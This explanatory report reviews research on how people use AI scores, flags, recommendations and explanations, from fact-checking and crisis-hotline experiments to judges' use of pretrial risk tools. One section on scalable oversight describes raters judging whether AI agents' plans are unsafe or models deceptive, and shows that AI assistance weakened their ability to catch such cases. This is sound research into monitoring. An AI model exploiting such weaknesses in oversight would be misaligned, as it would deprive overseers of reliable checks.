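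Agarwal and colleagues call the three-level design "stoplight", but participants saw the average for each band ("24%", "57%" or "81%") rather than a colour. When a hospital or court shows "medium", readers have to guess the number behind it, and they may guess differently. The experiment is therefore evidence that grouping scores can be harmless, but it did not test the words and colours that organisations usually use to label the groups.

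The most accurate design left many of the decisions to the AI. The AI decided the statements it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its score for each one, for an overall accuracy of 74.9%. When people instead saw the same "57%" for every uncertain statement, accuracy was 74.7%, a difference that could be chance. On the uncertain statements, people did about as well knowing only that the AI was unsure as they did with the exact score.

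Better AI shrinks that set of cases. Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, with web access. It classified 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. They checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label in the database, so its true accuracy is probably higher. People who saw its full score and made every decision themselves would be right about 83% of the time, less often than the model alone. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with the older model, but doing so would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

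The estimate assumes that people respond to a given percentage as they did in 2024. If they learned to trust the newer model more, they would lose less by making the final decision, but they would also do less of the judging.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Agarwal and colleagues answer much of this question in an appendix, where they ask what a designer should show people to get them to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. For their fact-checkers, the best design for this purpose is a yes-or-no signal that splits the scores at about 52%, almost exactly what worked for the loan specialists.

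In lending, the specialists had no private information, so agreeing with the AI was the same as being right. In fact-checking, people could run their own searches, so agreeing with the AI was not always right. A yes-or-no signal would have drawn them towards the AI on doubtful statements, where their searches were most useful. An organisation that installs a binary flag because it "improves decisions" therefore needs to know whether its staff have information that the system lacks. If they do, the flag may increase agreement but reduce accuracy.

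V(x) assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the percentage they see, not on how the designer produced it. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this fails when the person and the AI draw on the same facts, as in their loan files. Suppose a specialist sees "50%" for an application. If the AI really scored it at 50, she will probably be unsure too. If the designer has merged applications scored 0 with applications scored 100, she may be able to tell them apart at a glance, and so be much more accurate with the same "50%" in front of her. In the fact-checking data, people's assessments and the AI's were only weakly correlated once the truth of the statement was taken into account (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), so the assumption mattered less there.

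Threshold placement probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. If Dreyfuss and Hoong had tested only thresholds of 30 and 70, they would have concluded that coarse signals are useless. Agarwal and colleagues set their thresholds after measuring how people responded to every score, which few organisations do. The participants also differed. One group had years of experience with loans, and the other was a cross-section of the public judging trivia.

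### Overconfidence, and what a label can't teach

The fact-checkers looked less carefully when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when it rated it 50%. In the September test, people who saw the full score took an average of 44.6 seconds per statement, and people without it took 48.3. The full score saved about seven seconds on statements the AI rated above 75%, but only one second on those in the middle. Showing the score as three levels saved no more time than showing it in full.

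Although this drop in effort looks like automation bias, participants still overruled a confident AI too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Statements that participants reported as certainly false were true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. So people can put in less effort and still trust themselves too much, and a reviewer who often disagrees with the AI has not necessarily examined the case carefully.

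Whether people become less overconfident may depend on what they see day after day. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment from November in which 300 novices judged the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They trained with the right answers, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test alone. During practice, one group saw only the AI's label for each cell, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw probabilities more cautious than the AI's accuracy justified.

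All three groups classified cells slightly better afterwards, by about 3 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them. But only the group shown cautious probabilities became better at judging how sure to be. Its calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the error barely changed in the groups shown bare labels or accurate scores. The accurate scores were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they looked much like labels. This is awkward for designers, because the most accurate score for the current decision may not be the best one for training reviewers.

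### When there are more flags than time

Participants in the loan and fact-checking experiments could spend as long as they liked on each case, and the AI commented on every case it passed to them. An alarm, by contrast, is silent most of the time and interrupts someone who is doing something else. Researchers have studied these alarms for decades in settings such as cockpits and control rooms.

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. *Compliance* is responding when it sounds, and *reliance* is carrying on with other work when it is silent. Someone can do too much of one and too little of the other. For example, a nurse might ignore a monitor's beeps but still assume that the patient is fine when the monitor is silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, such as acting on a false alarm, and too much reliance leads to omission errors, such as missing a problem the alarm didn't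 detect.

False alarms reduce compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be real. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms also reduced reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when no alarm sounds, while misses seemed to affect only reliance.

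Matching is a poor strategy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In the screening example from the previous section, 180 of the program's 1,160 flags were right. A reviewer who matched that rate would open about 16% of the flagged files. If she picked them at random, she would find about 28 of the 180 real cases. The other 152 patients would get no benefit from being flagged.

One remedy is a graded alarm, which indicates how likely a real problem is. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested alarms that expressed this likelihood in colours or spoken words while people also did a tracking task. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with plain ones, also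 while people had other work to do. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied with more alarms and did better on both tasks. Letting people check the underlying data improved their response to both kinds of alarm, but with plain alarms, checking made them do worse on their other work.

If every flag looks the same, a busy reviewer can't tell which flagged files to open first. Suppose the program split its 1,160 flags, in invented proportions, into 160 red ones, of which 112 are right, and 1,000 amber ones, of which 68 are right. A reviewer with time for 300 files would find about 47 real cases if she chose at random among plain flags. If she opened all the red files and then 140 amber ones, she would find about 122.

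The finer signal helps here because the reviewer can't look at everything, a limit that neither of the economics experiments tested. It also changes which patients go without a review. With plain flags, each flagged patient with the condition has a 26% chance of review. With two colours, the 112 of these patients flagged red are certain to be reviewed, but the chance for the 68 flagged amber falls to 14%.

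## Does a flag leave more room for judgment than a recommendation or an explanation?

The loan and fact-checking experiments varied how much of a score people saw. Developers can also change only the wording. For example, a program that advises either calling the police or sending medical help can display its advice as an instruction to call the police or as a flag for risk of violence. The user learns the same yes-or-no fact either way. The best evidence that the wording matters comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), which tested both versions on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts.

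### The same advice as an instruction and as a flag

Participants read summaries of eight calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or contact the police, and their instructions were to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Adam and colleagues randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. (The summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have put people on their guard.)

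Other participants also got advice from one of two language models. Adam and colleagues made one model biased by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on just 2,000 short sentences. It then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model favoured medical help. Nobody told them that the model might be biased.

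Adam and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) between two groups. When the biased model gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary left out. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72.

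When the same biased model only raised flags, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79 for clinicians and 1.02 and 0.83 for non-experts. None of these differs clearly from 1, the value that indicates no bias. The margin of error for the clinicians' 1.12 reaches 1.65, so the bias there could be as large as the one the instructions caused. The margins for the other three ratios don't include the corresponding ratios for instructions.

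In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Adam says that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. He expects something similar in hiring, where an employer might respond differently to a note about an applicant's "possible lack of experience" than to an instruction to reject the applicant.

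### Did people judge the flags or ignore them?

People could also have stayed unbiased because they paid little attention to the flags. Adam and colleagues checked this by estimating how much the model's advice to call the police raised the odds that people called them.

| Form of the advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
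| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Suppose half of the clinicians would call the police in some case without advice. An instruction from the unbiased model would raise that share to about 73%, and a flag from the same model would raise it to about 61%. Among non-experts, the flag would raise the share from half to only 54%, a change that could be due to chance.

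For non-experts, then, the flags had no measurable influence, whether or not the model was biased. They avoided the biased model's errors but got no detectable benefit from the unbiased one. If staff treat flags this way, their employer could get much the same decisions without the software.

The clinicians gave some weight to flags from the unbiased model and none to flags from the biased one, as we would expect if they were exercising judgment. But each group had only about 80 clinicians, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the difference between their results (1.57 and 0.87) is borderline statistically significant. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have noticed that the biased model called for the police unreasonably often. If so, they were judging the model as a whole, which is useful but doesn't require weighing the facts of each call.

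Adam and colleagues recorded whether people called the police, but their experiment had no correct answer about whether a particular man was dangerous. The data therefore can't show whether clinicians overrode the flags more often when the flags were wrong.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found a similar loss of influence with another indirect form of advice. The experiment, on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, compared AI advice that recommended a treatment with advice that listed options to consider or options to avoid. The lists of options to avoid had relatively little effect on decisions, whether the advice was good or poor. They could still do harm, as when the AI advised against high-quality plans and the share of participants choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

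### Pilots and trauma doctors

Aviation researchers compared the same two forms of advice decades ago. In their terms, a *status display* describes the situation and a *command display* names the action to take. For *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither.

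Pilots handled icing better with either a status display or a command display when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots who had no display, especially if they had a command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This supports Adam and colleagues' finding that instructions do more damage than descriptions when the system is wrong. But bad information also hurt the performance of pilots with status displays, though not that of the hotline participants, possibly because hotline participants had the whole summary on the screen, while a pilot in icing conditions has little time to check the display against anything else.

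Trauma teams work under similar pressure. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 2025) tested 35 medical providers from six US health systems on 12 cases based on real injured children. A voice read out each child's condition, and providers had about two minutes to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI support in three cases, and in three others a display organised the findings as they were read out and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two treatments. That gave 12 recommendations, and the researchers deliberately made three of them wrong.

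In this experiment, providers' odds of making the right decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays could also be due to chance, so the experiment shows that the combination was better than no support, but not that it was better than information alone.

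Providers were selective about the recommendations, or at least slow to follow them. In about a third of the decisions, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the rest, their final answer agreed with 132 of 203 correct recommendations (65%) and 34 of 71 wrong ones (48%). These figures overstate the AI's influence, because most providers had already picked an answer when the recommendation appeared. Providers switched from the wrong answer to the right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times, and from the right answer to the wrong one after a wrong recommendation only twice.

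The timing also raises a doubt about the main result. Of the final answers that providers chose while the voice was still reading, 64% were right when a recommendation was due at the end and 55% when it was not, although nobody had seen a recommendation yet. Some providers in the first group later switched away from wrong answers, which raised the percentage for the early answers that remained, but too few switched to explain the whole gap. Part of the apparent benefit of recommendations therefore probably came from something else, possibly chance.

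Eighteen providers said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve had ignored them. One emergency physician valued recommendations that conflicted with a first decision, even if the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident worried that they would be afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency.

The interviews Mastrianni and colleagues held while designing the displays also suggest that careful wording has limits. One physician said a "medium risk" label would only raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" If readers treat a description as an instruction, or if their employer requires a set action at each risk level, developers gain little by leaving out the recommended action.

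### Reasons that persuade and reasons that people can check

Studies of AI explanations have mostly disappointed supporters, who hoped that people would follow a bare instruction less readily if they could see the AI's reasons and spot the bad ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised. As in the loan experiment, anything that made people agree with such an AI would raise their accuracy, including blind trust.

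They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

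When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they did better than either they or the AI did separately. Adding explanations brought no measurable improvement. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. But the average hid opposite effects on beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could already see the AI's mistakes.

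Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two leading answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve, perhaps because they could suspect an answer was wrong without knowing the right one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that when reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the AI's answer. They tested this with mazes because they could vary the effort involved.

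Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the program also highlighted the AI's route through the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the route highlighted, because following a highlighted line is far easier than solving a maze that size. When the program gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people did no better than with the answer alone.

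People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. A simple calculation shows why. A check can earn the bonus only if the AI is wrong, so if it is wrong a fifth of the time, a check is worth at most 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth at most one cent even with the larger bonus. People then have less reason to check any single answer, unless checking also takes less effort.

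These mazes are unusual because the explanation amounts to a proof: anyone who looks can tell whether the route passes through a wall. In one version the program coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but the program was then pointing out the error for them. By contrast, highlighted phrases in a review show which words influenced the AI, and a person can agree that those words are positive and still be wrong about the review. A circle around an artery on a brain scan is somewhere in between, because a doctor can look and see whether the vessel is blocked, but only with training.

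Newer experiments mostly agree with Bansal and colleagues. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photos and technical specifications. Written explanations improved people's accuracy but also made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants also saw the separate assessments from the photos and the specifications. They followed the AI more when the two agreed, although the experiment set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing the two disagree made no difference to people's decisions. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement.

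An explanation doesn't always make people follow a recommendation more closely. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension-choice experiment with 400 participants, adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no measurable difference to how closely participants followed it.

An explanation may not describe how the AI reached its answer. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reasons for another AI's predictions about people's incomes and about whether defendants would reoffend. GPT-4 had no information about how the other AI worked. The researchers told it to explain how each fact about the person might support the prediction, so it gave reasons whether the prediction was right or wrong. Showing people these reasons, all together or one at a time, did not significantly improve their accuracy.

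Li and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicted how people would react to each reason and showed only those likely to lead to a good decision. Accuracy rose, and people accepted fewer wrong predictions. Like the personal thresholds in the loan research, this method works by steering the reader. A reviewer who sees two reasons out of seven cannot know that a program left out the other five because of how it expected her to react.

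### Evidence without a verdict

AI companies face this problem when they check their own systems. They pay people to rate AI answers, and they use the ratings to train and test new models. As the answers get harder to judge, the raters need help, most obviously from another AI. Researchers call this work *scalable oversight* or *amplified oversight*, and it aims to let people supervise systems that may know more than they do.

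Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) studied raters who judged whether individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI helper searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Over 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the helper was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. The researchers therefore gave those sentences to people and tested which parts of the helper's work to show them.

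They compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. The only help that made raters significantly more accurate overall was search results with selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict. When the helper's hidden verdict was right, raters with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

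Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 85%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, which cancelled the gain. Seeing a verdict with a confidence score also made raters do worse when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone was the closest thing to a flag in this experiment. It helped when the AI was right and did harm too small to distinguish from chance when the AI was wrong, but it brought no clear improvement overall. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict. This neither helped nor hurt, possibly because raters ignored the arguments.

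In the best arrangement, the AI decided the sentences on which its confidence was high, and a majority vote of raters with evidence decided the rest. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

This advantage depended on who the raters were. In a later round, when the pool had more practice, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% for individual raters at the start. The evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

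Quotations also give an AI far more influence over what people read than a flag does. Jain and colleagues point out that the helper may have found good evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion, which would explain why its evidence did no harm. The experiment did not include a system that selected quotations to support a false answer, so its result does not cover that case.

People seem to want the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on various claims, with its degree of certainty and two source documents they could open. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In an early trial, people had focused so much on the documents that they neglected the AI, so Warren and colleagues instead had participants choose, within five minutes, between using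 the AI's prediction and doing more research. Participants who also got a written explanation used the documents less. Where the evidence is placed also matters. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, sources were behind links, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

Raters in the evidence-only group at Google DeepMind didn't know the AI's verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who do know it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and a rater who has seen a usually reliable AI's answer may already believe it. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered hard questions with two possible answers, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. All could discuss each question with the model, and half first had to read its arguments for both answers.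 Reading both sides brought no overall improvement, though it helped people on the questions the model had got wrong.

In the second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, some with research guidance from the model and some without. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer can therefore check outside evidence and become more confident in an error, and an employer who counted how many sources she opened would miss that risk.

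The largest test so far is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) by Shi, Christ and colleagues, which covers many kinds of oversight. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

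Shi and colleagues designed and tried two kinds of help meant to avoid blind agreement. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. It often left very little, filling in 96% of the parts on one set of questions about cultural knowledge.

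With both methods, raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the share that raters got right fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the split questions. These comparisons between conditions don't cleanly establish cause, and the helpers sometimes gave different answers from the ones Shi and colleagues scored. Yet raters often had the right answer available. In one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one.

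This problem did not show in overall accuracy, which rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with the split questions because raters agreed more often with the AI when it was right. The same method lowered raters' accuracy from 89.7% to 84.9% on detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, which are the cases an overseer most needs to catch.

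## What happened when judges and caseworkers were given risk scores?

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home and whether they must first deposit money as bail. Many judges get a risk score to help them. Unlike most volunteers in experiments, these judges have experience with these decisions, often hear things about the defendant that the score leaves out, and can lose an election over one bad release.

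### From a criminal record to a recommendation

More than 40 US counties use a points system called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its designers derived the points from 750,000 past cases (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight details of the current charge and criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It leaves out race and sex.

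According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, a guide from the initiative that supports the tool, the points become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judge sees both scores, and possibly a flag for a raised risk of arrest for a violent offence. The second score is easy to misread because it covers "new criminal activity", which APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) defines as an arrest. A high score on this scale therefore predicts an arrest, whether or not the person has committed a crime.

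The recommendation to the judge comes from a grid, or matrix, that is separate from the scores. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes the grid as matching each pair of scores to a suggested level of release. A table then lists the conditions for each level. The City of New Orleans' grid, published as *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, has five levels. Defendants who score 6 for risk of missing court get level 5 whatever their other score, while those who score 4 can get any level from 2 to 5. A violence flag moves a defendant up one level.

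Local officials can draw the grid differently, so two counties may give the same defendant the same scores but opposite advice. As with a threshold, whoever draws the grid decides how much risk to accept. Courts often introduce the scores and the grid together, so many studies of "risk scores" can't separate the effect of the scores on judges' decisions from the effect of the grid.

### Kentucky added advice to a score that judges already had

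Kentucky had risk scores before it had the recommendation. In early 2011 the state's courts were using an older points system. A court officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describe the case. The officer could mention that the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but did not give the number of points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

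In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Albright used the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. By setting the cutoff at 14 points, legislators were asking judges to be more lenient. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

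Albright studied about 131,000 cases. Release without money bail became about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants. Some of that increase might have come from the score rather than the recommendation, because the law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff.

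Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk.

### Did judges follow the advice to avoid blame?

A judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing new about him from the recommendation. Albright therefore argues that it must have changed what the decision could cost the judge. In a simple model, a judge sets money bail when

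chance of misconduct if released × cost to the judge of that misconduct > chance that bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of that detention

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would face a penalty of 10 units in public anger. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, for which she would face a penalty of 2 units. The expected penalty is 2 units for misconduct and 1 unit for jail, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, the penalty for misconduct may be only 4 units. The expected penalty for misconduct then falls to 0.8 units, and she releases the same defendant at the same risk.

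The bail data show that the advice affected judges' decisions apart from the information in it, but they don't show that blame was the reason. Judges may also have felt bound to respect the legislature, or preferred not to give a reason for overriding the advice, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. All three explanations predict the same change in decisions. Albright's abstract for a later version is more cautious than the 2025 paper. It attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and doesn't mention liability.

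Elections provide better evidence that fear of blame affects how judges use algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. An approaching election makes a bad release more dangerous for the judge, but it doesn't make the algorithm more informative, and there is no obvious reason why it would make overrides harder to record.

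Kentucky's judges usually rejected the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge followed it for only 37% of these defendants. The share who got out before trial rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the recommendation.

That small rise is compatible with Albright's large effect because many defendants pay their bail and go home. For them, a more lenient decision changes the terms of release but not whether they get out. The change also faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits, according to Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, the first of the law.

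Kentucky's judges therefore neither ignored the recommendation nor copied it. It is harder to tell whether they weighed it against other facts, because the court records don't show what the officer and the judge discussed on the phone. A judge who gave "flight risk" as a reason may have heard something worrying about the defendant, or may have given that reason in every case.

### Virginia's judges had another goal

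In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and for sex offenders. For the nonviolent group, the guidelines recommended avoiding jail or prison if the score was below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Their risk was nearly the same, but judges got different advice about them. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

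The advice influenced judges in Virginia as well, but they followed the recommendation to avoid jail or prison less than half the time. The scores did not change the overall share of nonviolent offenders whom judges locked up or the average length of their sentences, but defendants with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

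Part of the reason is age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they see young offenders as less to blame. The tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, they add that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

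These judges were weighing what a defendant deserved, not how accurate the score was. A 19-year-old's high score may be a good prediction and still a poor guide to what he deserves. This makes it harder to test whether people override a system when it is wrong, because a recommendation can be factually wrong or can leave out a goal the decision is supposed to serve.

In the courts where judges responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants widened. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also used their discretion to treat white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

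For sex offenders, the tool could only allow longer sentences, and those just above the cutoff did get sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Yet sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter after judges began using the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges a "political shield" for leniency they already favoured. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. This explanation fits Albright's account, but Stevenson and Doleac offer it as one possibility. The scores may also have persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

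### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment in a working court, whereas those studying Kentucky and Virginia had to work around the way the state introduced the tool. In Dane County, staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout of it only when the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The printout showed the scores, the matrix recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

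The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. This table gives results for the first year of the trial, using figures from Imai and colleagues and from a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
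| Signature bond, and the defendant missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Signature bond, and the defendant did not miss court | 487 | 484 |
| Decisions that matched the matrix recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The last row suggests that the printout influenced the judge, who agreed with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The number of people who got cash bail stayed about the same, but which people got it changed slightly.

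Seeing the printout did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can see how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to solve this problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of defendants who would turn up for court if given a signature bond. In the printout group, 51% of all defendants got a signature bond and didn't miss court, compared with 52% in the other group. The share who got cash bail but would have turned up without it must therefore also have been about the same. The opposite mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court, can be observed directly and was equally common in both groups.

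The recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting both missed court dates and violent arrests, whether or not the judge saw the printout. Too many of them were for cash bail. When the judge's decision differed from the recommendation, the judge was right more than half the time on either measure.

Much of this apparent good judgment could be simple leniency. In 162 of the 232 cases where the judge saw the recommendation and rejected it, the matrix called for cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. Only about 6% of all defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so someone who rejected cash bail recommendations by coin toss would also have been right about violence most of the time. Counting this way also gives needless cash bail the same weight as a violent crime by someone on release. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations look too severe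 unless a new crime is considered harmful enough, and a county might well consider it so.

The trial cannot show which part of the printout influenced the judge. It could have been the scores, the recommendation, or merely having the criminal history on one page. The researchers also didn't have everything the lawyers said at the hearing, so they can't tell whether the judge had a good reason for each override. A trial in four Utah counties partly avoids this problem, because judges there decide from a written file without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the files (*Triage Score*, 2026). If two defendants have the same scores but different outcomes, the researchers can at least look for the reason in what the judge read.

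### Do judges' overrides improve on the algorithm?

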